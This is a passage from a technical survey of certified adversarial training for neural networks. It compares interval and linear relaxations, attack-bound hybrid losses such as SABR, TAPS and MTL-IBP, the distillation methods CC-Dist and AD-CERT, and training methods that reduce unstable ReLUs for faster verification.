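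Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient. Under IBP, each bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. Under DeepZ or CROWN, each bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, because the slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights and the slopes of successive layers multiply. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For three linear layers of 100 units with ReLUs between them, it is 1 for IBP and hBox, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. These are worst-case limits, and real bounds may be much simpler, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

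IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. That fits the table, but with only five relaxations, many other explanations would fit too. Jovanović and colleagues ran a better test that held other things nearly constant. They widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU by a fixed margin of 2, then compared this with strictly tighter versions whose margin was smaller but jumped as the bounds changed. The fixed margin gave 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The tighter version reached 78.3% with widely spaced jumps, but fell to 24.9% when the jumps were 300 times as dense and to 11.3% at 1,000 times, about the accuracy of always answering with the same digit. Discontinuity can therefore harm training more than tightness helps it, although these jumps were artificial and widely spaced ones did no harm.

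Existing relaxations proved difficult to repair. Keeping CROWN's lower line fixed and adjusting the bounds for inactive units to match makes it continuous, but also makes the bounds much looser and the trained networks worse. None of the modified relaxations that were tested beat IBP.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar view by watching the loss during training. A linear relaxation bounds each output by an expression g·x + b, whose slopes g change with the weights. They proved a limit on how much the loss gradient can change from one training step to the next, and part of that limit depends on how fast g changes. For IBP, g is always zero, so that part vanishes. On CIFAR-10, as the radius grew towards 8/255, the dual bound and CROWN-IBP started with lower losses than IBP. But their losses varied much more along the gradient direction, and both ended with lower certified accuracy. Jovanović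 and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a continuity that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox lack, so it can't explain those methods' results.

The experiment that followed doesn't depend on the theorem. Lee and colleagues built a variant of CROWN-IBP that adjusts the lower lines with one gradient step, which tightens the bound and sets most of the slopes to zero. This variant has both tight bounds and a smooth loss. The table shows certified accuracy for a shallow CIFAR-10 network, verified with each method's own bound.

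| ℓ∞ radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no shift | Dual bound | Smoother variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The dual bound beats IBP by almost 7 points at the smallest radius but does worse than IBP from 6/255 upward. The variant beats IBP at every radius, though only barely at 16/255. This also suggests why CROWN-IBP's shift to IBP works at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues thought the tighter bound gave IBP a good starting point, whereas Lee and colleagues attribute the success to the smoother loss that IBP brings in as the radius grows.

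### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, removing them should let tight bounds win. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

For any loss that doesn't grow too fast, this average provably has no jumps and can be differentiated any number of times. Averaging also makes local minima shallower. The effect is sensitive to σ. In one test on a small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

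Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the team estimated its gradient in two ways. One is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which draws random changes e, compares the losses at θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights along each e in proportion to the difference. It uses only loss values, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. But 256 loss evaluations explore at most 128 directions, while even a tiny network has thousands of weights. Some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards.

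Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) estimates the gradient by averaging the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but the proof about smoothed losses doesn't fully cover it. In the one-weight example above, the gradient of the CROWN bound is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so averaging these gradients can't capture the drop at the jump.

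The table gives certified accuracies under the same complete verifier. The third and fourth columns show ordinary gradient training, and the last two show CROWN with smoothing.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network (number of weights) | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with PGPE | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN3-tiny (1,100) | 82.46% | 68.47% | 85.00% | 82.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN3 (6,800) | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 41.14% |
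| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 (281,000) | 45.36% | 53.16% | – | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN3 (6,800) | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN5 (281,000) | 29.12% | – | – | 25.25% |

On the tiny MNIST network, smoothing turns a 14-point deficit against IBP into a small lead. This strongly supports the optimisation account, although some of the gain may come from starting the PGPE runs from adversarially trained weights. The paradox hardly exists on CNN5 at 2/255, where CROWN already beats IBP by almost 8 points without smoothing, and smoothing adds less than 2 more.

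At 8/255, CROWN training still does worse than IBP, even with smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so that a network needs IBP's strong regularisation to become certifiable. This explanation seems incomplete, because attacks alone cut the accuracy of the CNN5 trained with smoothed CROWN to 25.93%, below the 29.12% that the verifier proved for the IBP network. The network trained on tighter bounds is therefore less robust as well as harder to certify. Starting from the IBP-trained weights and continuing with smoothed CROWN raised certified accuracy only from 29.12% to 29.25%.

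Computing time is the other obstacle. Going by the team's figures for one epoch, training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 takes about 350 GPU-hours with RGS and one with IBP. RGS itself only doubles the computation. Most of the rest comes from computing CROWN bounds, which took too much compute for the team to use on CNN7. A wider CNN5 with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, more than the 55.99% of an IBP-trained CNN7 with 17.2 million. But MTL-IBP, a method that mixes an attack with interval bounds, reaches 64.41% on CNN7 in the CTBENCH results.

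### What each relaxation can certify exactly

Even with a perfect optimiser, a relaxation can help only if its bounds are accurate on some good networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box. This requirement is stricter than the one in the existence theorem for IBP, which allows a small error.

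Tighter relaxations can be exact for more piecewise linear functions of one variable. IBP can be exact for every monotone function of this kind, but not for |x|. CROWN and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex functions. On the interval from −1 to 1, IBP gives |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) an upper bound of 2, although its maximum is 1. This loose bound was the obstacle in the earlier three-point example. The triangle relaxation avoids it by bounding the two terms above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

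The triangle relaxation is also exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, each bend of a convex function needs a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. The triangle is exact for every combination of directions, so for a function with ten bends it is exact for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks. CROWN is exact for only one combination if its lower line is always the flat one. Baader and colleagues therefore expect that tighter relaxations could yield better networks once someone solves the optimisation problem.

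With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to give an exact bound for a function as simple as the larger of x and y. A network can compute this function as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this equals 3/2, although the true maximum is 1.

Every other finite ReLU network that computes this function has the same problem. Each has a point on the line x = y around which every ReLU either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. Baader and colleagues showed that one can replace the network near this point with a single-ReLU network without loosening the triangle bounds. That replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are not exact. The result also covers IBP, CROWN and DeepZ, because the triangle is the tightest relaxation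 that treats each ReLU separately.

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs jointly. They can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they too are inexact for some networks. In their example, the first layer and its ReLUs turn a square of inputs into a triangle with two thin spikes, which reach the points (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that shape. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. Even the best layer-by-layer relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. The error can be arbitrarily large for other networks, and bounding any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem.

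Unlike single-neuron relaxations, multi-neuron relaxations can be made exact for any ReLU network. Mao and colleagues proved that this can be done by rewriting the network with a polynomial number of extra ReLUs, without changing the function it computes. In principle, training for such a relaxation would therefore not rule out any function that a ReLU network can compute. But solving these relaxations takes far more computation than computing CROWN bounds, which already takes too much for training CNN7.

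## Losses that combine attacks with bounds

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss, while IBP training overestimates it. Since 2022, the leading methods for ReLU networks have minimised a value between these two estimates.

Such a value is generally not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss and may be lower than it, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of training unsound. The certificates are still sound, because a verifier computes them from the final weights after training, and its proofs hold regardless of how those weights were produced. The training loss affects only how many images the verifier can certify.

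### SABR: interval bounds on a small box

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Certified Training*, applies IBP to a small part of the ball. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set a small radius τ = λε.
2. Run PGD in the full ball and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. Move that point inwards, if necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
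4. Pass this box through the network with IBP and compute the certified loss from the resulting bounds.

If ε is 2/255, λ is 0.1 and the attack raises a pixel value by the full 2, the small radius is 0.2. Step 3 then moves the centre to +1.8, and the box covers changes from +1.6 to +2. Ordinary IBP would cover changes from −2 to +2, an interval ten times as wide. SABR becomes adversarial training when λ = 0 and IBP training when λ = 1.

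The SABR loss is too low if the worst point lies well outside the small box. It can also be too high, because IBP still overestimates the worst-case loss inside the box.

Making the input box ten times smaller makes the output box more than ten times smaller. The ReLUs cause this, since each linear layer just multiplies the radius by a fixed factor (usually between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured). When a box is tiny, almost every ReLU is either active throughout, which preserves the width, or inactive throughout, which reduces it to zero. If 20% of the units are active, the average width falls to a fifth. When a box is huge, every unit is unstable and the average width falls only to a half. Trained networks tend to have more inactive units than active ones, and Müller and colleagues proved that in this case the average output radius grows more than proportionally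 with the input radius.

A smaller output box also shifts training toward classifying the attacked image correctly. For an image that IBP cannot certify, the loss is roughly the wrong class's lead at the centre of the box plus the radius of the output interval. Shrinking the radius makes the lead a larger share of the loss.

In the CTBENCH results of Mao and colleagues, SABR gains about 10 points of clean accuracy and almost 8 points of certified accuracy over IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. At 8/255 it gains about 4 points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy.

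### TAPS and STAPS: bounds first, then an attack

TAPS divides the network instead of the ball. IBP passes the whole ball through the first layers, which gives a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the values that give the highest loss after the remaining layers. The box includes hidden values that no image in the ball can produce, which raises the loss, but PGD may miss the worst values in the box, which partly cancels this error. COLT also attacked hidden layers, but it trained the network in stages, whereas TAPS trains all the layers together.

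Joint training requires a gradient from the attack point back to the edges of the box, because the first layers determine those edges. No such gradient is well defined, so Mao and colleagues devised a rule called a gradient connector. The derivative of a hidden value with respect to an edge of its interval is 1 when the value lies on that edge, and it falls linearly to 0 at the midpoint. If the interval is [0, 4] and the attack chooses 1, the derivative is 0.5 for the lower edge and 0 for the upper one. A simpler rule, with a derivative of 1 on the edge and 0 everywhere else, would switch abruptly and leave many values without a gradient.

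TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class. A single attack on the total loss returns one point, and the network may classify that point correctly even though it misclassifies others in the box. Each separate attack searches for the largest lead that its class can have over the correct class, and the loss combines these leads. The attacks therefore need more computation as the number of classes grows. Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss to keep the network easy to certify.

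STAPS combines the two methods by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

On a small convolutional network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was six times smaller than IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. Certified accuracy improved much less. In the CTBENCH results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the better of TAPS and STAPS certifies 64.21% of images, 0.6 points more than SABR, but its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower.

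### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed that the particular way of combining attacks and bounds matters less than being able to adjust the balance over the whole range. They call a family of losses expressive if a single number α between 0 and 1 controls it and three conditions hold:

- The loss equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the loss from the verifier's bounds at α = 1.
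- It lies between these two values for every other α.
- It increases continuously with α.

SABR meets this definition, with λ as α. De Palma and colleagues added three simpler examples. CC-IBP mixes the leads of the wrong classes before computing the loss, while MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP mix the losses themselves:

CC-IBP loss = loss computed from [(1 − α) × leads at the attack point + α × IBP bounds on the leads]

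MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss

Exp-IBP loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α

For example, with an attack loss of 0.4, an IBP loss of 2.4 and α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.60. The Exp-IBP loss is about 0.48, and the CC-IBP loss is about 0.51 for two classes. All three would be too low if the true worst-case loss were 0.7 and too high if it were 0.45.

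The same α therefore has a different effect in each loss. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs at about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the best value was around 0.5 for all three.

### What changes as α falls

Clean accuracy rises steadily as α falls, because the interval bounds restrict the network less. The share of images that IBP alone can certify usually falls. Empirical accuracy and the certified accuracy found by a complete verifier are less predictable, and either may rise before it falls. At first, the network classifies more images correctly, and branch-and-bound can still verify robustness despite the looser bounds. Below some value of α, the bounds are too loose even for branch-and-bound, and certified accuracy drops.

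Melis and colleagues saw this pattern with their loss, AD-CERT, on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean and empirical accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The best α thus depends on the verifier and the radius. It can be smaller with a stronger verifier, but needs to be larger at a larger radius, where branch-and-bound is less effective.

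The best α may not be the one whose loss is closest to the true worst case. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, holding out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds per class on 100 of the held-out images, and chose the α with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss. At that α, the training loss was on average higher than the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

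The result at 2/255 is more conclusive because branch-and-bound gives an upper bound, so a training loss above it must also be above the true worst case. A small α doesn't guarantee a low loss, since an IBP loss of 100 would still add 1 to the MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.01. Training on a value between the attack loss and the IBP loss produces better networks than training on either, but the most accurate estimate isn't necessarily the best one to train on. This may explain why the much greater precision of TAPS improved results so little.

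Tuning accounts for much of the apparent progress. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, CC-IBP reached 38.61% clean and 26.39% certified accuracy, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for STAPS, the best earlier result. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR, its clean accuracy rose from 28.97% to 38.68% and its certified accuracy from 21.36% to 25.85%. This supports their view that the exact formula for the loss matters little.

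### CC-Dist: copying a robust teacher's features

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values, usually while also learning from the labels. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher, to pass on some of its higher clean and empirical accuracy to a certifiable student.

CC-Dist came first, in February, from De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The teacher is a CNN7 trained with ten-step PGD, and the student is another CNN7. The student imitates the teacher's features, the values that enter the final linear layer. For each feature, the method takes the student's value at the attack point and its IBP interval over the whole ball, then shrinks the interval towards the attack value:

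lower end = (1 − α) × value at the attack point + α × IBP lower bound

upper end = (1 − α) × value at the attack point + α × IBP upper bound

The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unaltered image to the farther end of this interval. Suppose the student's value at the attack point is 1, its IBP interval is [0, 5] and α is 0.1. The shrunken interval is [0.9, 1.4]. If the teacher's value is 1.2, the farther end is 0.3 away and the penalty is 0.09. The full loss is

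CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + (5/w) × sum of the penalties

where w is the number of features, so the second term is five times the average penalty. The two terms fit together closely. Passing the shrunken intervals through the final layer with interval arithmetic gives exactly the mixed leads that CC-IBP uses.

De Palma trained six networks with each method. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, average clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and average certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

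The teacher has to be robust. With a normally trained teacher, clean accuracy at 2/255 was almost the same, but certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, a point less than CC-IBP achieved without a teacher. But a stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. On TinyImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture had higher clean and empirical accuracy but produced a worse student, perhaps because De Palma trained it for only 30 epochs instead of 100.

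Distillation adds little to the training time on CIFAR-10 but almost 70% on TinyImageNet, where the teacher needs longer training. The students also take an estimated 55% longer to verify at radius 2/255.

### AD-CERT: copying the teacher's probabilities

In June, Melis and colleagues published AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's output probabilities:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image) + α × IBP loss

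KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Training thus pushes the student's output on an attacked image toward the teacher's output on the original. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT keeps the teacher entirely separate from the interval bounds.

Melis and colleagues proved that, for a given attack point, the first term has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, the best lead for "dog" over "cat" in the student's scores is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however large the lead becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite best lead makes the loss smoother.

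AD-CERT is not an expressive loss, because its first term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. CC-Dist also doesn't meet the definition in practice. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, both methods search for attack points in a ball about twice the size of the certified one, and a point outside the certified ball can have a higher loss than any point inside it.

The student needs to be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term at 2/255 and trained the student to match the teacher only on unaltered images, the student's empirical robust accuracy was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Matching on attacked images raised it to 73.62%. In full AD-CERT training at 8/255, also giving the teacher the attacked image as input lowered clean accuracy by almost 2 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 points.

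The table shows each method's clean accuracy, followed by its certified accuracy. The first four rows come from CTBENCH, and the TAPS/STAPS row gives the results for whichever of the two had higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
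| TAPS/STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, and CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy. At 8/255, the methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, all well below the 40.39% of SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture. At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 48 more of the 10,000 test images than CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.31 points higher than CC-Dist's, but its clean accuracy is 3.7 points lower.

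### The controlled comparison

Melis and colleagues also trained both methods in the same library, with the same teacher, settings and verifier. The AD-CERT figures differ slightly from those above, partly because this comparison used an earlier, untuned setting on TinyImageNet. The last column gives the certified accuracy that De Palma reported for CC-Dist.

| Data and radius | AD-CERT, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | CC-Dist certified, De Palma |
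|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 27.88% |

CC-Dist kept its clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy was 4.8 points lower at 2/255 than in De Palma's paper, and 4.3 points lower on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist may regularise the student too much, because it also uses interval bounds in the distillation term. This doesn't fit the results very well. Extra regularisation from interval bounds normally lowers clean accuracy and makes a network easier to certify, but here CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy and the lower certified accuracy. When De Palma removed the bounds from the distillation term, certified accuracy at 2/255 hardly changed (64.22% instead of 64.60%).

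Tuning is a more likely cause, since the shared settings were those chosen for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. They note that α and the penalty on weight size match De Palma's values, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged only from 33.75% to 34.81%. They didn't report the same test at 2/255, where the gap is largest. The two set-ups also use different verifiers and handle batch normalisation differently, so the cause remains uncertain.

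It is also unsettled whether a student should copy its teacher's features or outputs. De Palma's output-based version of CC-Dist reached 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, about one percentage point less than the feature-based version. But the output-based version applied the teacher's signal to scores that already included interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT applies it only at the attack point.

De Palma tuned CC-Dist on the evaluation images, as most earlier researchers had done with their methods, and chose among teachers by how well their students performed. Melis and colleagues adjusted α by hand and tried few settings because complete verification takes so much computation. Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on the test images inflates results. After tuning several older methods equally thoroughly, they found that SABR generally did better on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified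 accuracy at the smaller radii. A half-point lead in a published table is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

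## Training networks that complete verifiers can handle

Unstable neurons account for most of the computation in complete verification. The losses in the previous section reduce their number indirectly, by tightening bounds on the network's output. Other methods directly train each ReLU to stay either active or inactive throughout the ball.

### Why unstable neurons are expensive

A verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, it can replace the ReLU with a linear function without losing precision. Only neurons with l < 0 < u may need splitting. Each split removes one neuron's relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, but it leaves two problems to solve instead of one.

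For example, a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 might compute

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

All four ReLUs are unstable. The output equals |x₁| + |x₂|, so its maximum is 2. The task is to prove that it stays below 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. Splitting on the sign of x₁ makes the first two ReLUs stable and lowers the bound to 3 in each case, which is still too high. Splitting both cases on the sign of x₂ lowers the bound to 2. The search tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 problems.

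Now suppose that training changes the last two ReLUs to ReLU(x₂ + 1) and ReLU(1 − x₂). Their inputs lie between 0 and 2, so both are always active, and the verifier can add their formulas to get exactly 2. The maximum of y is now 3. Proving that y stays below 3.5, which leaves the same margin as before, takes one split and three problems. With ten inputs instead of two, the original tree would have 2,047 problems, and stabilising half of the pairs would reduce it to 63. (The triangle relaxation needs no splits in this simple example, but it does in most larger networks.)

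The stabilised network is easier to verify, but its output no longer depends on x₂ at all.

### The ReLU-stability loss and pruning

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a stability penalty to adversarial training:

RS loss = sum over all ReLUs of −tanh(1 + l × u)

The product l × u is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for one whose bounds have the same sign. With l = −1 and u = 2, the penalty is 0.76. It falls to −0.66 if l rises to −0.1, and to −0.96 if l rises to 0.5.

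Interval arithmetic can make the bounds too wide but never too narrow, so the loss penalises every unstable neuron and some stable ones. To reduce this error, Xiao and colleagues used the same cancellation as in the example above, combining the weights of successive layers wherever a ReLU is certain to be active. In the third layer of one MNIST network, ordinary interval arithmetic overcounted the unstable neurons by 120.5%, and the improved version by 36.8%.

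They also made the networks sparser to simplify verification. Their verifier translates each image into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each unstable ReLU needs one such variable, and zero weights simplify the constraints. An ℓ1 penalty pushed many weights towards zero, and pruning then removed any weight smaller than 0.001. A second kind of pruning removed rarely used non-linearities. If a ReLU was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero, and if it was inactive on fewer than 10%, they let its input pass through unchanged.

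The table shows the effect of adding these steps one after another on MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 505.3 | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 502.7 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 278.2 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
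| + RS loss | 101.0 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, while the others cover the whole test set with a limit of two minutes per image. Even so, the ℓ1 penalty clearly accounted for most of the reduction in solving time. Pruning small weights nearly halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, so sparsity helps even without making more ReLUs stable.

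The RS loss made verification another 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, depending on the radius, and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. An MNIST network trained with a heavier weight on the loss had 84% fewer unstable ReLUs than one trained without the loss and was 65 times faster to verify, but its clean accuracy was one percentage point lower.

### IBP-R: shrinking the triangles

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, designed a penalty around the relaxation that the verifier uses. Their method, IBP-R, adds up the areas of the triangles for all unstable ReLUs:

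penalty for one ReLU = ½ × (−l) × u if it is unstable, and 0 otherwise

For the earlier ReLU with inputs between −1 and 2, the area is 1. IBP supplies the bounds, so the penalty needs little extra computation. The rest of the loss is adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty, except that the attacks search a ball at least 1.6 times as large as the one to be certified. A network that withstands these stronger attacks tends to have a larger margin inside the smaller ball, so the verifier can succeed with looser bounds.

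The main competing method was COLT, whose stage-by-stage training also includes a stability penalty. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy, compared with 78.37% and 61.88% for COLT. IBP-R took 2.6 hours to train, while COLT took 8.5. The network of Xiao and colleagues had reached 45.93% certified accuracy at this radius.

Branch-and-bound needed surprisingly few splits on the IBP-R network. The verifier solved an average of 931 subproblems for each image it settled within the 30-minute limit, and it ran out of time on 5.7% of the correctly classified images. The number of splits was low partly because of the rule for choosing which neuron to split. De Palma and colleagues chose the neuron whose triangle appeared to loosen the current bound most, whereas an older rule needed 5,185 subproblems on the same network. *Lookahead Branching for Neural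 Network Verification* (2026) also treats the choice of neuron as essential to speed.

IBP-R was much weaker at 8/255, certifying 27.87% of images compared with 34.42% for plain IBP training. The IBP network had about eight times as many weights, which may explain part of the difference. De Palma and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty for training images on which the attack succeeded, since one counterexample proves the network is not robust on that image, and tight bounds can't change that. This raised clean accuracy at 8/255 from 51.43% to 52.74% but slightly lowered certified accuracy.

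### Consistent neurons without interval bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, encourage stability without computing any bounds. They call a neuron consistent if its input has the same sign for the original image and for a changed image in the ball. Their loss is

cross-entropy loss on the original image − β × consistency

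An attack searches for the changed image with the lowest consistency, and training then raises the consistency for that image. Because a sign has no useful gradient, the method compares the two lists of neuron inputs in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Another term keeps the network's outputs similar. Smaller layers get more weight because constraining the large middle layers too strongly could limit what the network can learn.

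This stabilises neurons only indirectly. A neuron that has the same sign on two images may still switch elsewhere in the ball. Cosine similarity can also stay high when a neuron switches. For example, the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998, even though the second neuron has changed sign.

The method still worked better than the alternatives that Liu and colleagues tested. They trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3 and verified them at several radii, allowing two minutes per image. On a network with 1.9 million weights, their method certified 46.3% of images at radius 0.2, while the RS loss and two forms of adversarial training certified at most 2.3%. At radius 0.3, none of the methods certified any images on this network, although 52.5% of the neurons in the consistency-trained version were stable. On a network with 0.16 million weights, the consistency method certified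 60.1% of images at radius 0.3, and the best alternative certified 35.5%.

Liu and colleagues left IBP training out of these comparisons because they considered it slow and unstable. That is a serious omission. In the CTBENCH results of Mao and colleagues, the verifier certified an IBP-trained network on 93.80% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, though both the network and the verifier differed from those used here.

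### Branch-and-bound inside the training loop

The methods described so far prepare a network for a search run after training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) carries out part of the search during training. Its method, CT-BaB, trains controllers for simulated systems such as pendulums and drones, and produces a proof that the system settles into a target state from any starting point in a given region.

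That region is far too large for a single bound to be useful, so CT-BaB divides it into boxes and trains on a certified bound for each. After every epoch, it splits each box it cannot yet certify in half along the input dimension that gives the lowest loss on the two halves. The boxes therefore end up smaller where the proof is harder. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of the whole region.

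On the hardest system, a drone model with eight inputs, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. By the end of training, 94% of them needed no further splitting. Verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the best earlier controller, and the proof covered a region 164 times as large. When the same controller was verified from scratch, without the boxes from training, verification had not finished after 12 hours.

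CT-BaB splits inputs rather than neurons, which is practical only for systems with few inputs. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons during training as a possible way to handle larger inputs.

### Why the number of unstable neurons isn't enough

Verification is not the only task in which unstable neurons are costly. Engineers sometimes train a network to approximate an expensive calculation, then use a mixed-integer solver to find the input with the best output. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested several penalties meant to speed up this search:

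- The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all neurons.
- The stability penalty is the average distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one.
- The relaxation-gap penalty measures how far the solver's linear relaxation falls below the network's true output at training points.

The table shows results for a network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to approximate a standard test function with many local minima. All the penalties have the same small weight.

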